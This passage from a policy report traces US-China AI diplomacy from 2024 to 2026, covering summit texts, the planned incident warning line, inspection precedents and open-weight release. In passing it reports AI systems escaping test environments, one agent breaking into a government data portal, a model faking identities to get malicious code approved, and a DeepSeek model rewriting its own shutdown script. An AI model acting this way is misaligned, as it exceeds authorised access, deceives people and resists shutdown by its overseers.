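Most of the multilateral texts since that summer show little about where the United States and China agree. The World AI Conference, which China hosted in July, ended with a *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). A chair's statement needs no signatures, so it is evidence only of the host's views. The BRICS countries, which include China but not the United States, issued their own declaration in September.

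The United States and China both belong to the G20, whose technology ministers agreed on a text in North Carolina in early September. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced it in *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) describes the aim as faster innovation, investment and growth. *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026) gives the subjects as AI, research, intellectual property, worker training and supply chains. Catastrophic risk may come up under AI, but nobody presented it as a main subject. The G20's leaders do not meet until 14 December, in Miami.

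A White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Taken literally, that rules out a joint agency, but less than three weeks later Bessent proposed the AI warning line to Chinese officials. The administration seems to object to large bodies that might regulate American companies, and may not object to a narrow arrangement with one rival.

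### Why they refused

A change of government explains much of the American record. The Biden administration accepted every text it was offered, but the Trump administration refused the Paris statement three weeks after taking office. It reportedly objected to wording close to what the United States had proposed eleven months earlier in its UN resolution, which called for a "gender and racial equality perspective" in AI policy and listed damage to "information integrity" among the risks of AI.

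But the same president's officials refused to sign in Paris and then signed in New Delhi, at the next summit in the series. The difference in content probably explains the change. The Paris declaration mentioned gender equality and backed the planned UN panel and dialogue. The New Delhi text omits both references and instead includes respect for "national sovereignty" and support for "industry-led voluntary measures". Brookings also finds the American endorsement noteworthy after the refusal in Paris.

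The Paris statement contained nothing on catastrophic risk, so the US refusal to sign it does not rule out a joint agency, though people often cite it as proof that Washington will not cooperate on AI safety. The refusal shows that the Trump administration dislikes diversity language and UN processes, and a treaty about engineered viruses could omit both.

Objection to the forum is the explanation that best fits the UN vote. In February 2026 the panel had not yet published anything, so the Americans can't have been objecting to its findings. They may have disliked some of its members, since they criticised the panel "as currently constituted", but their main complaint was that the UN should not be dealing with the subject. Nine days later they endorsed the New Delhi text, which no UN body had produced. But the same administration had let the panel's founding resolution pass, so even this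 objection has not been constant.

China's one refusal is harder to explain, since its government had not changed. China might have resented being left out of the leaders' session in Seoul, but CSIS notes the Bletchley hosts had used the same invitation list, and China signed there. Human rights language is also an unlikely reason, because the Bletchley Declaration and the American UN resolution both contain plenty of it.

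In Seoul, the ministers added plans to promote outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their countries and to have their AI safety institutes cooperate. China had no such institute until CnAISDA launched the following year. TC260's first framework covered the same dangers four months after Seoul, so China probably refused because it wanted to avoid the commitments, not because it denied the dangers. But China didn't explain its refusal, and one refusal isn't enough to be sure.

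### How little a signature can mean

The texts that both governments accepted became vaguer about frontier models over time. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 warned of catastrophe. The nearest equivalent in the American UN resolution of March 2024 is "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors", at the end of a long list that includes inequality and discrimination. The Chinese resolution that July mentions only "potential risks and challenges". In New Delhi in 2026, the signatories could agree only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

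Over the same period, both governments became more specific at home, in TC260's frameworks and in the White House's review of models with strong hacking abilities, though someone who read only the declarations would think both had lost interest. In July 2026, Brookings published a briefing called *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Six weeks later, both governments joined the G20 consensus, which was general enough that they could do so without resolving their differences.

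Even the Bletchley Declaration, the strongest text that both countries signed, leaves room for two readings. The signatories mentioned disinformation and deceptive content as well as biotechnology and cybersecurity. A Chinese official could sign it thinking of content security, an American could sign it thinking of engineered viruses, and the text would support both. The signatories also agreed that countries might classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which would allow China to keep its list of 31 risks.

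The Bletchley signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. That promise is hard to break, because a government that did nothing for ten years could say that it had not yet found action appropriate. The Seoul ministers' promise was easier to check because it set a task, producing thresholds, and a deadline, the Paris summit. The United States signed up to that task, but China did not. The Paris summit's statement contained no thresholds, so it was clear that the deadline had been missed.

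## US-China statements on AI, 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. They held no other dedicated AI talks that year. In 2026 Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and discussed AI each time.

### Geneva, May 2024

According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team at the Geneva talks. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, supported by the CAC, the state planning agency, and the science and industry ministries. Other parts of the Chinese government usually handle technical negotiations on AI, so Beijing probably saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington.

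The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, but gave no details in public. Geopolitechs thinks they meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, particularly export controls on chips. The two teams also discussed technical risks, but as far as outsiders know, neither side's complaint was about engineered viruses or loss of control.

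They also disagreed about which forum countries should use to govern AI. China wanted the United Nations at the centre, while the United States spoke of building "global consensus" and was wary of words like "rules" and "standards". The two sides issued no joint statement and started no joint project. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump returned to office, his administration showed little interest in resuming the AI talks, and the two governments mostly argued about chips.

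### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced anything, so the American account came from television interviews, which Geopolitechs transcribed.

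Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor. "It does not really work that way too much," he said, then added that "we want to have some guardrails".

Treasury Secretary Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which would include terrorists and criminal gangs. Of the American proposals to China, this came closest to an agenda on catastrophic misuse. It left out loss of control, since an AI agent can escape from a laboratory without terrorists or criminals being involved. It would also be hard to apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download them.

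Nobody seems to have published such a protocol. When the two governments announced their September agreement on AI, neither mentioned non-state actors.

### The summer's escapes

Several incidents that summer showed what the two governments might need to warn each other about. In June an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data when a security barrier blocked it. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reports in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) that the agent found a way into a data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, took internal files and tried to write to the server. CCTV calls it the first time an AI has broken into a government system on its own.

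OpenAI gave a milder account, as reported by EconoTimes. It said that a model entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. It apologised publicly on 28 September.

The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The same month, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the limits of a British test environment.

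Nobody died in any of these incidents. The Australian one matters most for diplomacy because an American company's agent entered a foreign government's computers without any American official telling it to. Australia is an ally, but if the computers had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had trouble telling the accident from espionage, which is the kind of mistake LaRoche worries about.

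The incidents made the subject more urgent, but the idea of a warning line probably predates them. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, an American think tank, told CCTV that the two governments had agreed on one in principle in May. The incidents did not immediately win over either government. When Amodei and other company leaders called for restraint in September, Trump called such fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States, as ChinaTechNews reports. By the end of the month, the two governments had agreed to set up the line.

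### Washington, September 2026

The first AI exchange of Trump's second term took place during the eighth round of trade talks, on the weekend before Xi's state visit. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic relations with the United States. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", and Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent had concentrated on creating the warning line.

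Diplomats and security officials had led the talks in Geneva, but finance and trade officials now led them, and the Chinese foreign ministry seemed to have handed over the subject. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. She suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). Global Times reports that the commerce ministry had said follow-up to the September consultations would go through the trade mechanism. Under this arrangement, the AI talks might end if the trade talks collapsed, and the trade truce between the two countries lasts only until 10 January 2027.

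Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that they should work together to prevent the misuse of AI. In Geneva, the Americans had accused China of misusing AI, but Xi now described misuse as a shared problem. Both governments can agree to prevent misuse as long as they don't define it. Both would count a terrorist using a model to design a virus, but Beijing might also count a dissident using one to write banned pamphlets.

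In the same Xinhua account, Trump said that AI mattered to humanity's future and that the two countries should keep talking. The account did not report his doubts about limits on AI. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes him as resisting curbs while Xi urged safeguards. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

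The White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews quotes the AI passages from both, and the table compares them line by line.

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
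| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their "establishment" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | A channel "for SI incidents" | A channel "for AI incidents" |

The two versions are so similar that negotiators presumably worked from a common draft. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which implies they counted the trade talks as the first. The Chinese wording set the meeting for November, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same month. The White House's "by November" would have allowed an earlier meeting.

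The difference in names is the most visible, but it has probably mattered least so far. On 29 September Trump signed an order requiring the US government to call the technology "super intelligence" and to stop recognising the term "artificial intelligence". According to CCTV, he said "artificial" suggested something fake. He did not say he wanted the dialogue to cover fewer systems.

Most AI researchers use "superintelligence" differently, to mean a system far more capable than any human. Someone who read the White House text that way could conclude that the warning line does not yet apply to anything, since today's agents would not qualify. The Chinese text cannot be read that way. If the two governments drafted a single binding agreement, American officials would be under an order not to use Beijing's term, and Chinese officials might refuse to use Trump's. They could instead describe the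 systems they meant, for example by what those systems can do.

"Risks and benefits" is a more important phrase because it covers almost any topic. A Chinese negotiator could argue that American chip controls deny China the benefits of AI. Bessent had kept chips out of his proposal for a warning line, but the description of the dialogue does not exclude them.

### Did China accept the American approach?

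At the Chinese foreign ministry's press conference on 28 September, a foreign journalist questioned Guo Jiakun about China's approach to AI. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports the exchange in *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). The journalist said that China had long favoured a comprehensive, multilateral approach, including ethical norms and procedures to keep AI under human control, while the Americans preferred something limited to safety and to warnings between particular parties. The new arrangement seemed to the journalist closer to the American idea. The journalist asked whether China was changing its position, and whether a bilateral arrangement could serve as a framework for governing AI globally.

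Guo did not answer either question directly. He said that China had always wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, but that it was also willing to stay in touch with the United States through the AI dialogue and other channels. He called this contact a natural part of stable relations between the two countries and an "important pathway" for developing AI for everyone's good, as translated in Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

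His answer suggests that Beijing sees the dialogue as an addition to the UN's work and has not given up its wider aims. If so, Beijing can accept a narrow arrangement with Washington without conceding that AI governance should be narrow. That is encouraging for a joint agency with a limited mandate, though Chinese officials might keep trying to widen the mandate.

The journalist's description was also a little too simple. A dialogue on all the risks and benefits of AI is broad, and the United States was not alone in proposing warnings. CCTV News' *习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下* (2026) reports that in July Xi had called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to AI risks. He was speaking at a Chinese conference about AI governance in general, so this does not show that he wanted a line to Washington. But a Chinese official could have accepted one without abandoning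 any known position.

### Two agendas for November

Chinese officials told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to state media, that negotiators had run short of time in September and left the specifics to November. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests three subjects for the November talks. Officials would first agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle how the warning line would work, including deadlines and consequences for failing to report. Finally, they would place AI in a broader exchange in which more countries could be heard.

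Under the last of these subjects, Yuyuan Tantian mentions models that threaten public safety and deepfakes that damage trust in society. Including deepfakes would bring the agenda close to content security. But the article appeared on a commentary account, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators would propose, even if some of them spoke to its writers.

Bessent described the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews. The Chinese summary of the agreement did not list those subjects, as EconoTimes points out.

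The two agendas overlap mainly on the warning line. They could also fit together on testing, because officials have to test a model before they can grade its risk. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow even that. Comparing test methods might be a good start, since a laboratory can explain how it measures a model's help with a virus without handing over the model. Some test questions would have to stay secret, though, because they could teach people what to ask.

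It was unclear whether the warning line was working yet. In early October CCTV broadcast Rudd's remark that, as he understood it, the line was already running. In November Bessent, who was in a better position to know, described the two governments as still setting it up.

Commentators have compared the line to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was an encrypted telegraph link. The Americans and Soviets signed the agreement for it in June 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and it was in service that August. Almost two months after the September agreement, Washington and Beijing had not said publicly who would answer the new line. The Cold War negotiators had an easier job in one respect, because both governments controlled their own missiles. An AI incident may start inside a company that has not yet noticed it or told anyone.

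### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Public accounts of what they said about AI differ considerably.

Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called on the two countries to improve communication and coordination, guard against AI anquan risks and always keep AI under human control. Xi had already used the phrase about human control in Shanghai in July, so it was standard Chinese language and not a concession made in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) translates anquan as "safety" in its headline and "security" in its text.

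Xinhua reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". In September it had quoted him as saying "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials were apparently willing to repeat Trump's term when reporting his words, but used their own when reporting Xi's. The two presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, but Xinhua does not say whether it will cover AI.

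Trump went further in his own account, telling NBC that he and Xi thought it good "to have at least minimum guardrails" on AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that "we didn't get into the definition" of "minimum".

The phrase does not appear in Xinhua's account or in the Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne, of Bessent's interview the next day, so the evidence for an agreement on guardrails is Trump's word. His exact wording is also a little uncertain. BigGo Finance may have translated his remarks back from Japanese, since it converts its dollar figures into yen.

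If Trump and Xi did agree on minimum guardrails, they may have meant only the warning line from September. Bessent listed a different result among the trip's major achievements, an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. Xinhua does not mention that either. Bessent also said the American lead in AI was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

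On the day he met Xi, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. BigGo Finance quotes him as saying, "Frankly, I won't allow that." He accepted, however, that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. He could still agree on a few guardrails directly with Beijing, just as his administration opposed new G20 oversight bodies in September but proposed the warning line. He would accept a joint agency more readily as a small office serving the two governments than as part of a global system.

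The promised November session may not have happened. Neither government had set a date by 17 November, and neither Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions one. On 24 November Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. By early December neither government appears to have announced that the session took place. Officials may have met quietly, or they may count the presidents' conversation as the session, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

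### What both governments have put in writing

The table sorts the main subjects of these talks by who raised them and whether both September texts include them.

| Subject | American side | Chinese side | In both September texts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks and benefits in general | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A warning line for incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human control of AI | Bessent | Xi | No |
| Misuse | Raised in Geneva; Bessent on non-state actors | Xi, without examples | No |
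| Testing before release | Bessent | Not publicly | No |
| A common way to grade risks | Not publicly | State-linked commentary | No |
| Chip export controls | Left out of the proposed line | Raised in Geneva | No |
| A central role for the UN | Not endorsed | Guo Jiakun | No |

Both texts cover a dialogue and a warning line. The dialogue's scope is so broad that it could include chips, jobs or chatbots' political opinions, while the warning line's is narrower but undefined. The governments promised only to exchange views and set up a channel. Neither passage requires companies to report an escaped agent or lets anyone inspect a model.

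Neither passage names political content. China did not make its list of banned topics a condition of agreement, and the United States did not ask for a promise on free speech. This is modest evidence that the two governments can leave their largest disagreement out of a text about incidents, though the evidence would be stronger if they had also defined an incident.

Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, since a warning line is useful only after something has gone wrong. Both governments already examine some models before release, the CAC mainly for content and the NSA for hacking ability. If each also tested whether models can help someone make biological weapons, they could compare methods and results without agreeing on anything else.

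## Sovereignty or shared values as the basis of cooperation

China's proposals for governing AI start from sovereignty, the principle that each government decides how to govern AI on its own territory, whatever its political system, without other governments judging the result. The United States and its allies have more often started from shared values. Under that approach, governments cooperate because they accept common standards for how a state treats people, such as human rights and the rule of law, and they may hold each other to them.

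### Sovereignty in China's proposals

In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (October 2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked companies that supply AI abroad to respect the host country's sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. It opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". It also said that all countries should have equal rights to develop AI, and that nobody should draw "ideological lines" or form exclusive groups to hold others back.

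The Chinese text of the Initiative is slightly stronger than the official English translation. It also calls on foreign suppliers to accept the host country's legal jurisdiction, a clause the English omits. The English condemns using AI to manipulate opinion, while the Chinese condemns using an advantage in AI technology (技术优势) to do so. The United States had the clearest such advantage in 2023.

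These principles bar other governments from objecting to China's content rules for chatbots, and they require foreign companies offering chatbots in China to follow the same rules. Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, took the idea further in his August 2026 *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, arguing that AI should not reflect only one country's culture and should fully respect every country's sovereignty. A joint agency that adopted this as a standard would have to judge models' output about other countries.

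CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, argues that in practice China's idea of cyber sovereignty means "deference to state control of information". This criticism is fair for the clauses on content, but the same documents contain proposals that would help against catastrophic risk. In the Initiative, the ministry supported testing AI according to its level of risk, keeping it under human control, and cooperating against its misuse by terrorists. It also backed UN discussions on creating an international institution to govern AI.

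The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) again lists respect for sovereignty among its principles and treats the UN as the "main channel". The UN suits this principle because each state has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its political system. The plan also calls for governments to share information about AI threats and for leading countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment".

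Under mutual recognition, China and the United States could each test the models developed at home and accept the other's results without sending anyone abroad. They would first need a common test method. The ministry proposed the platforms to help developing countries, so it may not have had the United States in mind.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, had signed by the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The United States has not signed. Jiemian's *Chair's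 Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) lists respect for "the sovereignty of countries and the diversity of civilizations" among WAICO's guiding principles.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the agreement article by article. WAICO's purposes include closing the gap between countries with and without AI, and dealing jointly with AI's risks. It is limited to civilian AI. Its functions include matching suppliers with buyers, training people, coordinating rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development, but not inspection. Its scope is very wide, but it has little authority. A legal scholar's proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, had envisaged a stronger WAICO that could harmonise safety standards and carry out monitoring.

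Although the organisation is based on sovereignty, its members can outvote one another. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 29 founders were members, 20 would make a quorum, and 14 of those could outvote the other six. (Magliveras puts the number at 13, which is just short of two-thirds.) So China has accepted, at least on paper, that an AI organisation can overrule a member, though this one has few powers that would worry a member.

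### Democratic values and reliable suppliers

Groups led by the United States and its allies differ in how they choose their members. The G7, made up of seven large democracies, started its Hiroshima process on AI in 2023 and tied it explicitly to democratic values. That October it published a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. Under the code, companies should check whether their models could help with biological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, copy themselves or threaten democratic values. China could accept the items on weapons and self-replication without changing its political system.

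The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. In the preamble to its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the parties recognise the value of extending cooperation to other states that ["share the same values"](#).

A country that did not help negotiate the convention can join only if every existing party agrees to invite it, so any one party could keep China out. The United States signed in September 2024, under Biden.

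The convention would do little about the dangers that worry people most. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, the convention allows exceptions for national security and does not cover defence. It also leaves out most research on systems not yet in general use, so it might not apply to an agent that escaped from a company's internal tests. ENSURED's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the negotiations, describes the trade-offs governments made to reach consensus, even though most of them already agreed about human rights.

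Under Biden, the State Department also based its wider technology diplomacy on values. Its *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) sought to align "rights-respecting" approaches to data with those of partner countries. The Trump administration's main AI grouping, Pax Silica, has a different basis. The State Department presented it as a way of "building coalitions, shaping markets, and advancing national interests", according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*.

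Pax Silica is meant to secure what AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries founded it in December 2025, and 25 signatories had joined by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank. In the founding declaration, quoted in Enewstime's *AI Dominance Push*, they set an economic test for partners by promising to work with reliable ones "committed to fair market practices". Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, were the eighth and ninth to sign, as the Hudson Institute records. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, reports criticism that the group leaves out Canada and Mexico. American officials still use the older language of freedom at times. When India joined, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg spoke of what happens "when free people join forces", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica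 declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*.

In mid-November 2026, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners also signed the San Francisco Declaration. They promised to protect sensitive AI technology that could give a hostile power a significant military or intelligence advantage, according to iNews24's *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

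On 16 November, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning whether the agreement would affect the coming summit. She replied that AI belonged to all humanity, and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). Her objection to exclusive circles fits Pax Silica well, but that group includes Qatar, so her objection to ideological lines fits the Council of Europe's convention much better. Mao did not threaten the summit, and the two presidents met three days later.

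| Group | What members have in common | How anyone checks on them |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Respect for sovereignty; open to any state | No inspection among its functions |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Democratic values | Voluntary reports by companies |
| Council of Europe convention | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Reports by governments |
| Pax Silica | Reliability as suppliers and partners | Non-binding |

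None of these groups can send inspectors into an AI laboratory, so shared values have not yet produced a deeper mandate than sovereignty has.

### What an agency could do under each principle

Whether cooperation rests on sovereignty or shared values, an agency would need a member state's consent to test a model there, because international officials have no general right to enter a country. The timing of that consent matters. If the government gives it once, in the founding treaty, the agency can plan inspections and a later refusal is a breach. If the government can decide each time, it will refuse when it has something to hide. Both arrangements are compatible with sovereignty, but a government that often invokes it will probably prefer to decide each time.

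Publishing a critical finding could cause more trouble than the test itself. In 2018, China voted against giving the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) the power to say who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. China had accepted the organisation's inspections for two decades, so it evidently saw a difference between establishing facts and assigning blame. China might more readily accept a joint agency that published a model's score against an agreed limit and did not comment on the government that let the company release it. American companies and officials might also prefer that, at least for American models.

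The two principles are incompatible on censorship. An agency founded on shared values could hardly ignore a member that forbids chatbots to describe the Tiananmen killings, while one founded on sovereignty would have to. An agency concerned with catastrophic risk would do better to stay silent about censorship, because condemning it would probably drive China out.

Silence would have a price, since human rights groups could accuse the democratic members of giving Chinese censorship their approval.

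Testers would sometimes find it hard to stay silent about censorship. Suppose a company's filter blocks a list of forbidden political words, and testers discover that detailed questions about a virus get through. They can report that the model answered the questions, but they can't explain why the safeguard failed without describing how the censorship works.

The American position on sovereignty has also moved closer to China's. The Trump administration invoked sovereignty at the UN and endorsed it in New Delhi, so it can less easily insist on shared values as a condition of membership. This shift might make it easier to leave censorship out of a joint mandate, but it makes the United States less likely to accept foreign inspectors.

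### Does sovereignty rule out inspection?

People who doubt that China would accept inspection can argue that sovereignty gives a government the final say on its own territory, and that inspectors would bring in an outside authority. AI makes the problem worse, because a Chinese company's political filters and its safeguards against weapons may be parts of the same system. An inspector examining the safeguards could learn what the state forbids and how it enforces the ban. The doubters can also cite Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026, printed in full in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026). He opposed "placing one country's security over that of others", an objection a Chinese diplomat could easily make to an American request to inspect.

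China has admitted foreign inspectors for decades. It was an original party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Members must declare certain chemical plants, including commercial ones, and let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit them. China has hosted hundreds of these inspections. The convention also lets any member request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The host cannot refuse outright, but it can negotiate access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. An AI treaty could protect political filters and trade secrets similarly, for example by letting inspectors send prompts to a model without seeing its code or list of blocked words.

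China also lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect some of its civilian nuclear facilities. In both cases China used its sovereignty to accept an obligation, as any state does when it signs a treaty. So sovereignty does not always rule out inspection.

The precedents do not show that China would accept inspection of AI, however. The nuclear precedent is especially limited. China is one of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons, so it offers facilities for inspection voluntarily and excludes its military sites. The chemical precedent is stronger because its duties are binding and apply equally to all members, but no government is known to have requested a challenge inspection, the most intrusive part of the system.

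Chemical weapons are also easier to define. Inspectors can compare a sample with a list of banned substances, and a country that has given up such weapons loses little by allowing inspections. A frontier model is a valuable commercial product with many legitimate uses, and an inspection might help a rival copy it. 王智远's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, points out that companies keep model weights and core code secret, so outsiders depend on the companies' own accounts of how serious an accident was. This secrecy would make inspection more useful but also harder to negotiate.

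A more recent and less encouraging precedent is China's rejection, in July 2021, of a World Health Organization plan for further research into the origins of Covid-19 that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China had not agreed to such audits in advance, and by then the accusation that the virus had come from a laboratory was public and politically charged. A joint agency that had to ask for access after an AI accident would face much the same situation. It would be more likely to get access if both governments had accepted routine visits beforehand, when neither was under suspicion.

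The United States has also resisted inspections. In 2001 it rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because they might expose companies' secrets. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds, though the treaty contains no such right. If Congress attached the same condition to an AI treaty, Beijing would probably demand one too, and either government could then keep inspectors away from the models that mattered most.

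## Open-weight models: safety measure or safety risk

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify, so a foreign government can test a frontier model of this kind without asking permission. CAISI did not need Beijing's consent or inspectors in China to evaluate DeepSeek's models. But by the time outside testers can download a model and discover that it gives too much help with a virus, anyone who wants that help can download the model too.

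### What release allows and what it rules out

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers both the benefits and the risks of open weights. It was produced jointly by Concordia AI and Zhipu, which is known abroad as Z.ai and publishes open weights itself. Access to the weights lets outside researchers check a developer's claims, and some research into how models work is impossible without it. Users can also keep sensitive data in-house. A hospital could run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a company abroad, and a security team could adapt one to search its own software for flaws.

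A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer see who is using the model or cut anyone off. Unlike a decision to keep a model closed, the release can't be reversed. In June 2026, American export controls required Anthropic to keep foreigners off its models Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Nobody could have switched off an open-weight model this way. Even if Zhipu publishes a safer version of its open-weight model GLM-5.3, existing copies of the old version will still work.

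Tse and colleagues deal only with misuse and accidents, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse. But in a test by Concordia AI itself, reported in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 percent of the time with the provider's filters on and 40 percent of the time without them. Someone who downloads the weights does not get those filters. This is one result for one model, but it suggests that the choice of release channel can affect the risk of loss of control as well.

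### How easily safeguards come off

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with some skill can undo those refusals in an open-weight model by training it a little further, which is called fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

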